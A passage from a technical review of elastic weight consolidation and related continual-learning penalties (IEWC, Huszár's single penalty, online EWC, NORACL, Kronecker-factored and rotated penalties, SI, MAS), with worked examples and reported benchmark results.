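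In the four-class example with logits (5, 0, 0, −5), the factors are now 0.67 for the correct class, 0.17 for each of the middle two and 0.00001 for the last. IEWC therefore restores the size of the importances without protecting the class the network has ruled out. It also works beyond classification. If the model outputs a single number and the loss is half the squared error, the division cancels the residual exactly and leaves the squared sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter, which is the Fisher information for a Gaussian with variance 1. Because the residual cancels, a badly forecast holiday no longer counts 900 times as much as an ordinary day.

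The damping term brings some of the old problem back. Compared with no damping, it multiplies an example's contribution by

$$\frac{\lVert r_n \rVert^2}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2 + \tau}$$

Wiest's default for $\tau$ is one hundredth of the median nonzero $\lVert r_n \rVert^2$ over the old examples. An example at the median keeps 99% of its contribution. An example whose output gradient is a tenth as long keeps half, and one whose gradient is a hundredth as long keeps about 1%. Because $\tau$ scales with the median, these fractions don't fall when the network becomes more confident about all examples equally, but examples learned far better than the typical one still lose most of their contribution.

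At a perfect fit, $r_n$ is zero and the undamped formula becomes 0/0. The level set then has no perpendicular direction, so the method cannot determine which movement to penalise. Wiest sets the contribution of such an example to zero. If every example were fitted perfectly, all importances would be zero and the penalty would vanish, as with EWC.

### Label noise, images, segmentation and diffusion

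Dividing by the gradient's size also limits the influence of wrong labels. In Wiest's small two-class network with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples accounted for 78% of EWC's total importance but 5.4% of IEWC's, close to their share of the data. With 20% flipped, the figures were 74% and 20%.

He then compared the methods on several kinds of problem. On ImageNet-R, again split into ten tasks, he trained only small matrices added to the layers of a pretrained image model. For segmentation, he used the VOC photo collection, where the network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. It learns 15 classes first and five more later, and is scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. To test label noise, he flipped some CIFAR-100 training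 labels and measured accuracy when the network was told which task each image came from.

| Test | Unprotected | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 29.0% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| VOC segmentation, overlap | 9.2% | 9.5% | 30.8% | 46.8% |
| MNIST diffusion, error (lower is better) | 0.0676 | 0.0296 | – | 0.0298 |
| CIFAR-100, no labels flipped, accuracy | – | 56.2% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
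| CIFAR-100, 10% flipped, accuracy | – | 51.3% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 25% flipped, accuracy | – | 27.7% | 46.0% | 53.2% |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, EWC lost half its accuracy and IEWC lost about 7 points. EWC-DR also lost much less accuracy than EWC, perhaps because it gives little weight to examples the network gets badly wrong.

Wiest chose the settings for the ImageNet-R, segmentation and diffusion comparisons using the same metrics that he reports, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. The segmentation result needs particular caution because EWC's overlap is nearly the same as that of unprotected training, and its selected $\lambda$ was 0.111, against 270 for IEWC. EWC's smaller importances should require a larger $\lambda$, so either the search never reached a useful range for EWC or EWC's few very large importances made every stronger penalty harmful. Wiest's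 explanation of the gains also fits segmentation poorly. In a classification test, the most heavily weighted examples counted over a thousand times as much as the least under EWC, and IEWC narrowed that range more than tenfold. In a simpler segmentation test with two classes, the range was about the same for both methods. It was also similar for diffusion, where there was no gain, as the explanation predicts.

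The most reliable comparison comes from a second ImageNet-R experiment, the one in which Wiest also compared sampled with observed labels. He fixed the procedure in advance, including the five values of $\lambda$ to try, and tested each method once on ten orderings of the classes. Final accuracy averaged 64.2% for EWC and 66.2% for IEWC, a gain of 2.00 percentage points (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). Joint training reached 82.0%, so the correction closed about a ninth of the gap between EWC and joint training.

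Tuning selected the largest available $\lambda$ for both methods, and Wiest had ruled out extending the range, so either might have done better with a stronger penalty. The damping may matter as much as the normalisation. In one validation run, making $\tau$ a hundred times larger raised IEWC's accuracy by another 2.6 points. Stronger damping again gives well-learned examples less weight, which suggests that weighting all examples equally is not best, though a single run is weak evidence.

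### Why EWC-DR fell below EWC

On ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scored 2.9 points lower than plain EWC and forgot slightly more, the opposite of Liu and Chang's results. The gap may be chance, since it is smaller than EWC's standard deviation across runs, 3.4 points. Wiest left EWC-DR out of the second experiment. But even if the two methods tied, EWC-DR would fall far short of its gains in the class-incremental tests.

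The main difference is probably tuning. Wiest tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method, choosing 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR. With a shared value, one of them would have been about a hundred times too weak or too strong. The MAS results support this explanation. MAS beat plain EWC in most of Liu and Chang's settings, but in Wiest's second experiment, with importances rescaled to the same mean, it reached only 46.0%, 18 points behind EWC.

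Liu and Chang also trained a whole network from scratch for 200 passes through the first task's data, enough to make it nearly certain about most training images. Wiest trained small additions to a pretrained model for two passes per task, which probably left more examples with usable gradients. He also squared each example's gradient separately, so gradients within a batch couldn't cancel each other in EWC. Each of Wiest's choices makes vanishing importance less severe, so the reversal has less to correct. Wiest did find EWC-DR ahead of EWC on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, by 3 points.

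## Three or more tasks in sequence

The derivation from Bayes' rule covers two tasks. When a third arrives, the penalty has to protect both earlier ones, and their importances and anchors can be combined in more than one way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues dealt with this in a few sentences. Huszár argued in a 2017 note that their rule counts the first task's data twice.

### One penalty per task

In the original rule, each finished task contributes a penalty with its own importances and its own anchor. During training on task C, the network minimises

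$$L_C(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F^A_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F^B_i\,(w_i - w^B_i)^2$$

Here $w^A$ and $w^B$ are the weights at the end of tasks A and B. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, a later benchmark for networks that classify graphs, also writes the EWC penalty as a sum with one anchor per past stage.

Huszár objects that keeping the penalty around $w^A$ after adding one around $w^B$ protects task A twice, which favours the earliest tasks. The network reached $w^B$ while the first penalty was pulling it towards $w^A$, so $w^B$ is a compromise between the two tasks, and a penalty around $w^B$ alone already protects A.

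### Huszár's single penalty

Huszár applies the Laplace approximation again at each new task. After task C, Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B, D_C) = L_C(w) - \log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) + \text{constant}$$

where $L_C$ is summed over examples. The data for A are gone, so nobody can compute the second term exactly. But the network has just finished minimising an approximation to it, the objective for task B:

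$$L_B(w) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_A F^A_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)^2$$

The next step is to expand this whole objective around its minimum, $w^B$. The slope there is zero, so only the curvature remains. The new loss contributes a curvature of about $\lambda_B F^B_i$ for each weight. The old penalty contributes exactly $\lambda_A F^A_i$, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. The result is a single penalty:

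$$L_C(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda_A F^A_i + \lambda_B F^B_i}{2}\,(w_i - w^B_i)^2$$

The penalty sums the importances from all earlier tasks and keeps only the latest anchor. By the same argument, a fourth task adds $\lambda_C F^C_i$ to the sum and moves the anchor to $w^C$.

### Three tasks and one weight

Suppose a network has one weight, and the losses for tasks A, B and C are half the squared distance from the weight to 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Each task then has an importance of 1, and the quadratic approximation is exact. With $\lambda = 1$, training on A ends at 0, and training on B ends at 0.5 under either rule. Training on C ends at 1.0 with Huszár's penalty, which has importance 2 and is anchored at 0.5, but at 0.833 with separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5.

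| Rule | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalty | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Separate penalties | 0.833 | 0.347 | 0.014 | 0.681 | 1.042 |

Joint training on all three tasks also ends at 1.0, so the single penalty does as well as joint training here. Separate penalties pull the weight towards the first task but raise the total loss by only 4%.

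The harm can grow with the number of tasks. In this example, the final weight is always a weighted average of the tasks' best values. Joint training and the single penalty give each of $t$ tasks a share of $1/t$. With separate penalties, the first task's share stays at one half however many tasks follow. Each earlier task $k$ gets $1/(k(k+1))$, and the latest gets $1/t$. After ten tasks, the first has 50%, the ninth 1.1% and the tenth 10%. If the best values rise from 0 to 9 in equal steps, the final weight under separate penalties is 1.93 instead of 4.5, and the total loss is 80% higher than under joint training. Steadily rising values are an unfavourable case, and the harm would be smaller if the best values were scattered around a common centre.

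### Can tuning hide the bias?

Huszár concedes that a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks can partly offset the bias, so experiments that set these strengths automatically may never reveal it. In the example, with a strength of 0.5 for task A and 1.5 for task B, the separate penalties give exactly 1.0 after task C. However, the lower strength for A protects it less during task B, which ends at 0.667 instead of 0.5.

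A single $\lambda$ shared by all tasks cannot give tasks A and B equal influence. After task C, A's influence is $1 + 2\lambda$ times B's, and this ratio approaches 1 only as the penalty vanishes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe one scaling factor found by search, so their experiments probably had this bias toward earlier tasks, whatever its size.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied to Huszár in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, accepting that the two penalties differ when there are more than two tasks but defending theirs as empirically valid. Huszár proves that keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task does not follow from repeating the Bayesian update, but he tests neither rule on a real network. The original penalty's success on permuted MNIST and Atari shows that it can protect a series of tasks, but not that it weights the first task fairly or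 that a single penalty would have done worse.

Separate penalties can help when the importances are wrong. Suppose the program estimates task A's importance as 0.25 instead of 1, which might happen if the network had become very confident about A. Training on B then ends at 0.8. After task C, the single penalty ends at 1.33 and separate penalties at 1.24, which is closer to the joint optimum of 1. The single penalty does not store A's solution, so it cannot correct earlier drift. Separate penalties keep pulling towards A's solution, and here the double counting partly makes up for the underestimate.

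Even so, the single penalty is the better default, because its behaviour follows from stated assumptions and its strength settings don't have to offset a known bias. Online EWC, which also uses one anchor, scored higher than plain EWC in Liu and Chang's tests, but their plain EWC baseline was probably too weak for the comparison to be conclusive.

### Separate penalties with corrected anchors

A program may need to separate the tasks again, for instance to return to an old data set and replace its contribution. Huszár therefore also gives a version with one penalty per task and corrected anchors. Leaving out the prior, the corrected anchor for task B is

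$$\tilde w^B_i = \frac{\left(\lambda_A F^A_i + \lambda_B F^B_i\right) w^B_i - \lambda_A F^A_i\, w^A_i}{\lambda_B F^B_i}$$

Huszár's printed formula omits the strength from the denominator, which makes no difference if the strength is 1. The correction removes task A's pull from $w^B$. In the one-weight example, it gives $(2 \times 0.5 - 0)/1 = 1$, which is task B's own best value. With separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1, the weight then ends at 1.0 after task C, as it does with the single penalty.

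To revisit B's data, the program drops B's penalty and treats the data as new. Each penalty also roughly estimates how much the loss on its task has risen, so a program can track forgetting without the old data. The formula for the corrected anchor divides by each weight's importance to B, so when that importance is close to zero, small errors can put the anchor far from any value the weight ever had.

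### Online EWC

In 2018, Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced online EWC as part of a scheme called Progress & Compress. In that scheme, one network learns each new task, and a second network then absorbs the result while online EWC protects what it already knows. The penalty has a single anchor, the weights at the end of the previous task, and a running total of importance:

$$\bar F_i^{(t)} = \gamma\, \bar F_i^{(t-1)} + F_i^{(t)}$$

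$F_i^{(t)}$ is the importance from task $t$ alone. The decay factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and also multiplies the old total in the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal strengths, this is Huszár's rule. With a smaller $\gamma$, the contributions of old tasks gradually shrink. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a task's contribution falls to 35% of its original size after ten further updates of the total. In the one-weight example, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives task C twice the influence of B and four times that of A, and training ends with the weight at 1.43.

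The fading is deliberate because, without it, a long enough sequence of tasks leaves the network too constrained to learn new ones. The designer may then prefer that the network gradually forget the oldest tasks. This suits an agent in a changing environment, but not a system whose first task matters as much as its last.

Schwarz and colleagues also normalise each task's Fisher matrix before adding it to the total, so that all tasks contribute at a comparable scale. Otherwise, a task with steep gradients can dominate the total just because of the units of its loss. Normalising also raises the importance values from a task whose outputs the network predicts with near certainty. But it discards information, since in the Bayesian derivation a task with more data should constrain the weights more tightly.

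*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* gives another derivation of online EWC, as a limiting case of a generalised form of variational continual learning. Variational continual learning fits a Gaussian over the weights during training, so the width of the Gaussian reflects the loss over a region. In the limit, that region shrinks to a point and only the local curvature matters.

Some programs keep a moving average of importance instead of a running total. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, use

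$$\tilde F_i^{(t)} = \alpha\, \tilde F_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, F_i^{(t)}$$

If the average and the total both start from zero and $\alpha = \gamma$, the average is $(1-\alpha)$ times the total. The weights keep the same relative importances, but at $\alpha = 0.9$, $\lambda$ must be ten times larger with the average to give the same penalty.

### How much memory each version needs

For a network with ten million weights stored at four bytes each, one set of importances or anchors takes 40 megabytes. The table excludes the storage for the network itself.

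| Version | Numbers per weight | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties, stored individually | 2 per past task | 800 MB | 8 GB |
| Separate penalties, merged | 2 | 80 MB | 80 MB |
| Separate penalties, corrected anchors | 2 per past task | 800 MB | 8 GB |
| Single penalty or online EWC | 2 | 80 MB | 80 MB |

Huszár points out that the single penalty has a constant storage cost. The original rule can have one too, because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed, the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. The merged penalty adds the importances and places its anchor at their weighted average:

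$$\bar w_i = \frac{F^A_i\, w^A_i + F^B_i\, w^B_i}{F^A_i + F^B_i}$$

In the one-weight example, the penalties at 0 and 0.5 merge into a single penalty with importance 2, anchored at 0.25. Merging saves memory but does not change the bias. It also prevents the program from later removing or reweighting a single task.

The difference matters more for large models. With seven billion weights at two bytes each, one penalty takes 28 gigabytes of storage, and ten stored separately take 280.

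### Why the network stiffens

Importances are never negative, so without decay their sum never shrinks. In the one-weight example, Huszár's rule moves the weight by a fraction $1/t$ of the distance to the best value for task $t$. The second task moves it halfway, but the tenth moves it only a tenth of the way. Joint training would give the tenth task the same share, so the smaller step is fair when there is only one weight. A network with many weights might instead fit the new task through weights that the old tasks don't need.

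Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a case with more weights, in which a network with one hidden layer must associate a random binary pattern with a binary outcome in each task. They split the best output weights for a new task into what the old weights already store and what the new pattern adds. Under EWC, the proportion of new information falls as $1/t$ in a network of fixed size. Storing the whole sequence would require about as many hidden units as tasks, so the designer would have to know the number of tasks in advance.

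A simplified calculation gives a similar law. Let the output be a weighted sum of $M$ hidden units, each with the value +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. Each task then adds 1 to the importance of every output weight, so after $t-1$ tasks each has an importance of $t-1$. If the old weights give an error of $r$ on the new pattern $x$, minimising the new loss plus the penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) changes the weights by

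$$\delta = \frac{r\,x}{M + t - 1}$$

Training on task $t$ corrects a fraction $M/(M+t-1)$ of the error in the new output. With $M=100$ hidden units, this is 99% on the second task, 50% on the 101st and 10% on the 901st. Joint training could usually fit 100 random patterns exactly, so the penalty begins to obstruct learning before the network reaches its capacity. The diagonal importances are the same for every weight here, and they don't show which combinations of weights can still change without affecting earlier tasks.

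Decay stops the network from losing all its capacity to learn new tasks. In the one-weight example, if every task has unit curvature, the weight moves a fraction of the way towards each new task's optimum, and that fraction settles at $1-\gamma$, or 10% for $\gamma = 0.9$, instead of falling to zero. This works only because decay weakens the protection of old tasks, which the network gradually forgets.

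### Adding room as tasks arrive

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, NORACL, combines online EWC with a growing network. It adds neurons to a layer when both the layer's units already produce largely independent signals and the current task's Fisher values are high compared with a running record of earlier ones. The new neurons' outgoing weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output. Their importances also start at zero, which leaves them free to learn.

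On ten permuted MNIST tasks, with no task label at test time, the average accuracy of fixed-size networks with two hidden layers rose with their size, from 41.9% with 12,900 parameters to 56.5% with 26,400 and 73.3% with 54,900. NORACL reached 79.4% with about 49,200. Other permuted MNIST experiments commonly use two layers of 400 units, which contain nearly half a million weights, so these smaller networks run out of capacity much earlier.

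Network size mattered far less when the tasks had more in common. On Split MNIST, where every pair of digits shared the same two labels, the three fixed networks scored between 71% and 73%. On a similar CIFAR-10 test with features from a frozen image network, raising the number of parameters from 82,000 to 1.5 million left accuracy at about 85%. A larger network therefore does not reliably recover the accuracy that EWC loses over a sequence of tasks.

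The longest test had 50 permuted MNIST tasks. Raghunathan and colleagues compared a small fixed network with two layers of 32 units, sized as if for only five tasks, a larger fixed network with layers of 75 and 32 units, and NORACL, which started with two layers of 32 units. They also counted the weights that were still free to change, counting partly constrained weights as fractions. Both accuracy and the number of free weights fell fastest in the small fixed network. NORACL overtook the larger fixed network within about ten tasks, although it never grew beyond that network's size. One likely reason is that weights present from the start accumulate importance from every task, while weights added later start with none. NORACL's final accuracy was only about 48%, and they expect that an even larger fixed network would have beaten it.

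### Learning without task boundaries

All these rules require knowing when a task ends, because that is when the importances are computed and the anchor is set. Data from a sensor or a reinforcement-learning agent may change gradually or without notice. The Atari agent of Kirkpatrick and colleagues inferred which game it was playing, but a simpler option is to update the penalty at fixed intervals. One reinforcement-learning method from 2026 recomputes the Fisher information every 10,000 steps. It uses successor features, which predict what an agent will encounter under its current behaviour.

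Updating the penalty at fixed intervals changes how much each task counts. Suppose the one-weight network has learned task A at 0 and now trains on B, whose best value is 1. If the program adds B's importance and resets the anchor after every interval, the weight is 0.5 after the first interval, 0.667 after the second, 0.75 after the third and 0.9 after the ninth. By then, B counts nine times as much as A. This is reasonable if each interval brings as much new data as the whole of task A. If the intervals repeat the same data, the program counts the same evidence for B nine times, and using a single anchor doesn't prevent this.

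An interval can also end while the network is still learning, which sets the new anchor at partly learned weights. Longer intervals make this less likely but leave a new skill unprotected for longer. If the program also applies decay, the interval determines how long old experience keeps its influence. With updates every 10,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a contribution halves in roughly 66,000 steps, regardless of how many new situations the agent has met.

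## Weights that matter only in combination, and other measures of importance

EWC stores one importance per weight, so its charge for moving one weight never depends on what the other weights do. Suppose an old task depends only on the sum of two weights, with the loss

$$L_A(w) = \frac{k}{2}\,(w_1 + w_2)^2$$

and the anchor at (0, 0). The curvature along each weight is $k$, so both weights get an importance of $k$. Moving them by (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged and costs nothing. Moving them by (1, 1) raises the old loss to $2k$. With $\lambda = 1$, the diagonal penalty charges $k$ for both moves.

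Tuning $\lambda$ can't correct both errors. Let $k = 1$, and suppose a new task requires $w_1 - w_2 = 2$, with half the squared error as its loss. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, but EWC with $\lambda = 1$ stops at (0.67, −0.67) and would reach (1, −1) only if the penalty were removed. If the new task instead requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, the tasks conflict, and joint training gives a sum of 1. EWC gives a sum of 1.33 with $\lambda = 1$ and needs $\lambda = 2$ to match joint training.

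The errors grow with the number of weights involved. If the old loss depends on the sum of 100 weights, raising each by 1 increases that loss by $5{,}000k$, but the diagonal penalty adds only $50k$. The weights can also move in 99 independent directions without changing the old loss, and the penalty discourages movement in all of them.

### Adding noise to a Breakout agent

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a deep Q-network trained on a single game, Breakout in the results they plot. At each noise level, the agent played ten full games, with fresh noise at every time step. They compared three kinds of noise:

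- Uniform noise disturbed all weights equally.
- Inverse-Fisher noise disturbed a weight more if its importance was low, which imitates the changes that EWC allows.
- Null-space noise disturbed only weights that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output.

Inverse-Fisher noise harmed the agent's performance less than uniform noise, whichever game it had learned, so the diagonal importances do carry information about which weights matter. Null-space noise did as much harm as inverse-Fisher noise, though it should have done none. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC rates certain weights as unimportant with too much certainty, and that this is probably its main limitation.

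A more likely cause of this result than missing interactions is that EWC measures importance at a single point, while the noise moves the weights some distance away from it. If a weight's average squared gradient is exactly zero at that point, its gradient is zero on every example, so its off-diagonal entries in the full Fisher matrix are zero too. Modelling interactions would therefore correct only some of the errors in the importance estimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also call the point estimate a significant weakness, and suggest Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over the weights, as a possible improvement.

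### Rotating the weights

In the two-weight example, a change of coordinates removes the interaction. Let $u = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The old loss becomes $k u^2$, so $u$ has an importance of $2k$ and $v$ has none. A diagonal penalty on $u$ and $v$ then exactly matches the increase in the old loss for any change in the weights.

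Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, applied this idea to whole networks. Rotating all the weights at once would require the full Fisher matrix and would break up the network's layers, so they rotate each layer's inputs and outputs instead. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, they find a rotation $U_1$ that makes the inputs uncorrelated on average, and a rotation $U_2$ whose transpose does the same for the gradients at the outputs. They then train

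$$W' = U_2^\top W\, U_1^\top$$

between two fixed layers that apply $U_1$ and $U_2$. Since $U_2 W' U_1 = W$, the network's outputs don't change, but EWC now measures and penalises changes in $W'$. After each task, the program multiplies the three matrices back together and computes new rotations.

The rotated Fisher matrix is only approximately diagonal, partly because the method assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. In one layer of a small digit classifier, rotation raised the diagonal's share of the matrix's energy (a measure of the total size of its entries) from 40.8% to 74.4%. The fixed layers that apply the rotations add no trainable weights, but they take memory and computation. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the two rotations contain 320,000 numbers, twice the layer's 160,000 weights.

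Liu and colleagues split the classes of each data set into two halves and gave the network no indication of which half a test image came from. They trained from scratch on MNIST and used a pretrained network for the other data sets. The table gives accuracy on the old and new halves after training on both.

| Data set | EWC, old half | EWC, new half | Rotated, old half | Rotated, new half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
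| MNIST | 85.8% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.5% | 51.5% | 30.2% | 54.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 42.3% | 48.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% |
| Stanford-40 (human actions) | 44.3% | 58.4% | 52.3% | 52.6% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, rotation improved accuracy on both halves. On the other two data sets it raised accuracy on the old half but lowered it on the new half, so a larger $\lambda$ might have given plain EWC some of the same gain. With Stanford-40 split into four tasks, rotation raised average accuracy from 23.0% to 37.2%. Accuracy on the first task still fell from 81.5% to 12.0%, while with plain EWC it ended at zero.

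### Keeping the interactions within a layer

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the interactions into the penalty itself. For each layer, they store two small matrices. $Q$ contains the average product of every pair of inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the curvature of the loss for every pair of the layer's units. The interaction between two weights is then the product of an entry for their inputs and an entry for their units. The matrix of all such products is called a Kronecker product. If $\Delta$ is the change in the layer's weight matrix, the penalty is

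$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta^\top \mathcal{H}\, \Delta\, Q\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the two-weight example, both weights connect equal inputs to one unit, so every entry of $Q$ is 1 and $\mathcal{H}$ is $k$. The penalty becomes $\frac{k}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$, which is the old loss exactly.

For a single old example, a layer's curvature has this product form exactly. Over a whole data set, the formula assumes that the inputs and the curvature vary independently. It also ignores interactions between layers.

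A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,000 weights, so its full matrix would have 100 million entries, but $Q$ and $\mathcal{H}$ together have only 20,000. The saving is smaller if a layer has many inputs. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, the two matrices take about seven numbers per weight, while EWC stores one importance per weight. A sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so an exact running total also needs separate matrices for every task.

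Ritter and colleagues trained this classifier on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. With the Kronecker penalty, average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost as high as with joint training and well above the diagonal versions. For the values of $\lambda$ they plot (1, 3 and 100), the Kronecker version beat the diagonal one on the first task, on the latest task and on average. The best value was 3, although the Bayesian derivation gives 1, so the penalty as derived was too weak. Huszár expected the Laplace approximation to make it too strong.

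These experiments also test Huszár's argument about counting early tasks twice, which he had left untested. On the 50 tasks, a single running penalty worked better than a separate penalty for each task, especially with diagonal importances. On a shorter sequence of five image collections, the choice made little difference.

On that shorter sequence, each collection had its own output layer. These are the final accuracies, in the order of training, with one penalty per task:

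| Collection | Diagonal penalty (EWC) | Kronecker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.83% | 97.85% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 94.73% | 94.92% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.13% | 89.31% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 79.80% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.29% | 58.78% |
| Average | 82.96% | 85.32% |

Nearly all of the gain is on the last two collections. Diagonal EWC already preserved performance on the early ones, so the better penalty mainly helped the model learn the later ones. One would expect this if the diagonal penalty had been blocking combined weight changes that do not harm the old tasks.

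Later researchers extended both ideas. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, lists a version that uses the full Hessian for small networks and another that adapts Kronecker factors to batch normalisation. EKFAC rotates each layer, as Liu and colleagues do, and estimates a diagonal in the new coordinates. But the plain diagonal remains common because it needs little memory and computation, which is why Garg and colleagues chose it in 2026.

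### Synaptic Intelligence

Other researchers kept one number per weight but measured it differently. In Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, a weight's importance depends on how much it contributed to the fall in the loss during training. If step $t$ changes weight $i$ by $\Delta w_i(t)$ and the gradient is $g_i(t)$, the loss changes by about $g_i(t)\,\Delta w_i(t)$ through that weight. The weight's total contribution is therefore

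$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta w_i(t)$$

and its importance is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(w_i^{\text{end}} - w_i^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c\sum_i \Omega_i (w_i - w_i^A)^2$, where $c$ is the penalty strength. The importances add up over successive tasks.

Dividing by the squared distance turns the contribution into a measure of curvature. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}h w^2$ and training moves the weight from $d$ to 0, the weight contributes $\frac{1}{2}h d^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ gives $\frac{1}{2}h$, so with $c = 1$ and a negligible $\xi$ the penalty equals the old loss.

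SI can also detect steep regions that the curvature at the anchor doesn't show. In an earlier example, EWC gave a weight an importance of 0.01 and missed a term $5w_2^4$ in the old loss. If training had brought that weight from 1 to 0, SI would have given it an importance of about 5. SI needs no extra pass through the old data, because training already computes the gradients.

Zenke and colleagues warn that noisy gradients inflate the contributions, so $c$ usually has to be below 1. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, SI's accuracy was similar to EWC's. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that SI can underestimate the importance of weights in a pretrained network, since some may be essential to a task yet hardly move during training.

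### Memory Aware Synapses

Aljundi and colleagues' own method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), measures how sensitive the size of the network's output is to each weight. For an output vector $f(x)$, the importance is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\,\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_n)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}\,\right|$$

The squared length of the output is a single number, so each example takes one backward pass however many outputs there are. The formula contains no labels, so a program can compute importance from any inputs the network receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always records the same kind of scene. MAS can protect the weights the network needs for that scene and leave the rest free to change. Liu and Chang object that MAS can also protect weights behind classes that the network has already ruled out.

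### Do all three measure the Fisher information?

Benzing argues that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, although neither was designed to do so. He published the final version as *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2022).

For SI, the argument starts from the noise. A program computes both the gradient and the training step from the same small batch. Let the batch gradient be $g + s$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $s$ is noise with mean zero. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, the weight's contribution should average $g^2$, but the program records $(g + s)^2$, which averages

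$$g^2 + \mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

When the noise is much larger than the true gradient, SI mostly records squared noise. The Adam optimiser, which SI's experiments used, divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The contributions then add up to roughly $v/\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, SI's importance measure is close to the square root of the Fisher information.

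Benzing tested this with two versions of SI. One used independent batches for the gradient and the step, which removes the bias. The other kept only the bias, so it multiplied each step by only noise. If SI worked for the reason its inventors gave, the bias-only version should fail. The table gives average accuracy on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on six task-incremental CIFAR tasks.

| Importance | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR |
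|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI without the bias | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias-only version did at least as well as SI. Benzing measured the bias at five to six times the size of the part that tracks the loss. SI's importances also had a correlation of almost 1 with $\sqrt{v}$ on MNIST. The correlation was weaker on the later CIFAR tasks. Benzing attributed this to the strong penalty there, and weakening the penalty brought the correlation back close to 1.

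The theory also predicts that larger batches will damage SI, because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while Benzing's method, which uses an estimate of the Fisher information better suited to large batches, reached 74.4%.

For MAS, Benzing takes the output to be the predicted probabilities. If the network is confident, the most likely class dominates the squared length of the probability vector, and the importance becomes roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability, whereas the Fisher averages the squared gradient. If gradients are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

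The bell-shape assumption is doubtful for confident classifiers. In the earlier example with a single score and a probability $p$ of "yes", the Fisher is $p(1-p)$ and the average absolute gradient is $2p(1-p)$, which is proportional to the Fisher itself, not to its square root. The square root better describes how the measures respond to a weight's effect on the scores, because doubling that effect doubles MAS but quadruples the Fisher.

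*Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (Kutalev, 2022) independently supports Benzing's broad conclusion. In a small network trained on ten permuted MNIST tasks, the correlations between the Fisher, SI and MAS were at least about 0.75 in every layer. The Fisher correlated even more strongly with the square of MAS than with MAS itself. But a fourth measure, the total signal that passes through a connection, correlated negatively with the others in the output layer, and Kutalev reports that it protects old tasks about as well as they do. Resemblance to the Fisher therefore can't be the only reason these methods work on permuted MNIST.

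The measures are similar but not interchangeable. If one weight is 100 times as important as another according to the Fisher, it is only 10 times as important according to the Fisher's square root. This difference hardly affected accuracy in Benzing's tests, but in Wiest's experiment with a pretrained image model, MAS scored 18 points lower than EWC.

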